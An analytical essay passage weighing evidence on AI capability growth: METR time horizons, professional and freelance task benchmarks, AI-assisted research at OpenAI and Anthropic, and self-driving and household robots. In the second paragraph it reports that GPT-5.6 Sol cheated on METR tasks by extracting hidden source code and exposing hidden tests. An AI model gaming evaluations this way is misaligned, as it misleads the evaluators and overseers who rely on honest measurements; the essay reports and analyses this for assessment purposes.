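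The recent time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the early ones. METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model to find where it starts to fail, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was only about four hours.

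GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, brought a different problem: it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
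|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so little data constrained the curve. METR considered none of the three figures robust and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for anyone who wants the work done, but it may understate what Sol could do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating.

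In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new suite has much longer tasks, so it can give Astra a figure of about a week. The steady growth is good evidence for the path claim, at least for software. Marcus thinks that much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters, checking programs and harnesses rather than larger models. If he is right, the path claim holds only if these count as modest additions.

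### How far the tasks resemble jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate. They involve no colleagues, and mistakes along the way have few consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong, because the graph measures something that other tests also measure. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a model's 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Witkin has better grounds for doubting that a horizon in hours can be converted into hours of someone's job.

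METR agrees with much of this. Its testers start without any background, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need far less time. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

In one of METR's own studies, Parker Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 pieces of code that models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written, and some did not fix the fault. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found the opposite error, with tests rejecting correct solutions.

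The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had adopted, and the researchers adjusted the models' scores to account for this. Even after this adjustment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes when a program did the scoring to about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The study probably overstates the gap somewhat, because a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again.

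The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are to be expected if reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers accounts for much of the recent progress.

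### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Two collections of paid work from autumn 2025 gave very different results. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing plan from supplied files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's work to be as good as the professional's or better 38.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

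The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Reviewers compared each model's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, the agent Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 on four (1.7%).

So the same model matched professionals in more than a third of comparisons on one measure and almost never on the other. This is partly because GDPval is mostly about documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects include animation, architectural drawings, product design and audio. The freelance projects are also longer, taking a freelancer about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task. Many of the models' submissions for these projects were incomplete, which makes them unusable to a client even if the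 finished part is good, and some contained files that would not open.

GDPval also leaves out a difficult part of the job, because someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files. Its scores show that models can often produce a professional document when a professional has set up the task. The freelance scores are better evidence of whether a model could take over a whole project, but they depend heavily on tools for images and design. Both comparisons of GPT-5 are more than a year old, and neither measures how Astra would do, but they are evidence against the view that the models of 2025 already met the definition in OpenAI's charter.

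### Research inside OpenAI

AI laboratories now publish figures on how much of their research is done by models. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that agents rarely did high-level planning.

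OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction.

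Naam argues that such data refute the popular forecasts. He calculates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations from METR's graph give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Suppose that the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's curve to the two success rates:

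| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. The 80% values are extrapolated a long way from two points, so they could be very inaccurate. But they suggest that Naam and the forecasters can both be right about the growth rate, because agents can now do longer tasks but haven't become much more reliable on short ones.

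The difference in level needs another explanation. Naam cites estimates that an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. That would account for most of the gap. The remaining factor of three or four may come from vague instructions and unreliable tools.

OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement. But as agents get better, researchers may also trust them with harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate will then understate the progress.

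Researchers evidently find the agents useful, since the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. But agents can be useful even in a narrow role. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

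### Research inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to judge whether Claude led a project. A model may overstate the role of another copy of itself, and outsiders cannot check the judgments.

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Their main estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI. But staff told the researchers that models contributed mainly as assistants and seldom by working alone.

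Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls in October, with speed-ups as high as 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

Even an accurate estimate of personal speed would not carry over to the company. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

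1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If f is one half and s is 12, the result is about 1.8, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. A twelvefold gain in coding could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate for the company.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR depends on such companies for access, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but readers have to take more on trust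 than they would with a public experiment.

### Research judged by outsiders

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished work for the NeurIPS conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, they knew the problems well enough to notice a weak result behind competent code, which an automatic test could easily have missed.

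METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public research project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models started from one of the later records, each with up to $10,000 to spend. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain.

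The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, but many were unoriginal. The agents still made some progress on a problem that people had already worked on intensively, which is hard to explain by recall alone. Their contribution was small compared with the volunteers'. Both papers and the speedrun predate Astra. The Riemann proof is a much greater achievement, but an expert guided that work and a program could check every step.

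### Driving and housework

Nearly all of this work takes place on a computer. When Musk announced in November 2026 that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", LeCun replied that no car yet drives at level 5, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. El Cronista points out that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in his post. One of the replies NDTV collected was that "superhuman" self-driving cars already carry customers.

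Both sides have their facts roughly right. Level 5 means driving without human intervention wherever and whenever a competent person could, and no company offers that. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain areas, which makes them level 4. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same places. If the company's study is sound, "superhuman" fairly describes the robotaxis' safety within those areas, but not their ability to drive wherever a person could.

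LeCun's comparison with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours is less careful. California requires 50 hours of supervised practice before a driver under 18 can get a licence. As another reply noted, the learner also brings 17 years of experience of the world. But that helps LeCun's broader argument, since he thinks machines lack this kind of experience.

His argument is stronger on housework. An eight-year-old can clear a table in an unfamiliar house without being guided remotely. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it did not always succeed. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot that October, it planned to have a person guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

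A system built only to drive is as specialised as AlphaZero, so robotaxis do not rebut LeCun on general intelligence. If AGI must do physical work, the lack of capable household robots counts against both the arrival claim and Musk's claim of superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against the core claim, because a robot can also fail because of its hands, sensors or a shortage of training data about movement.
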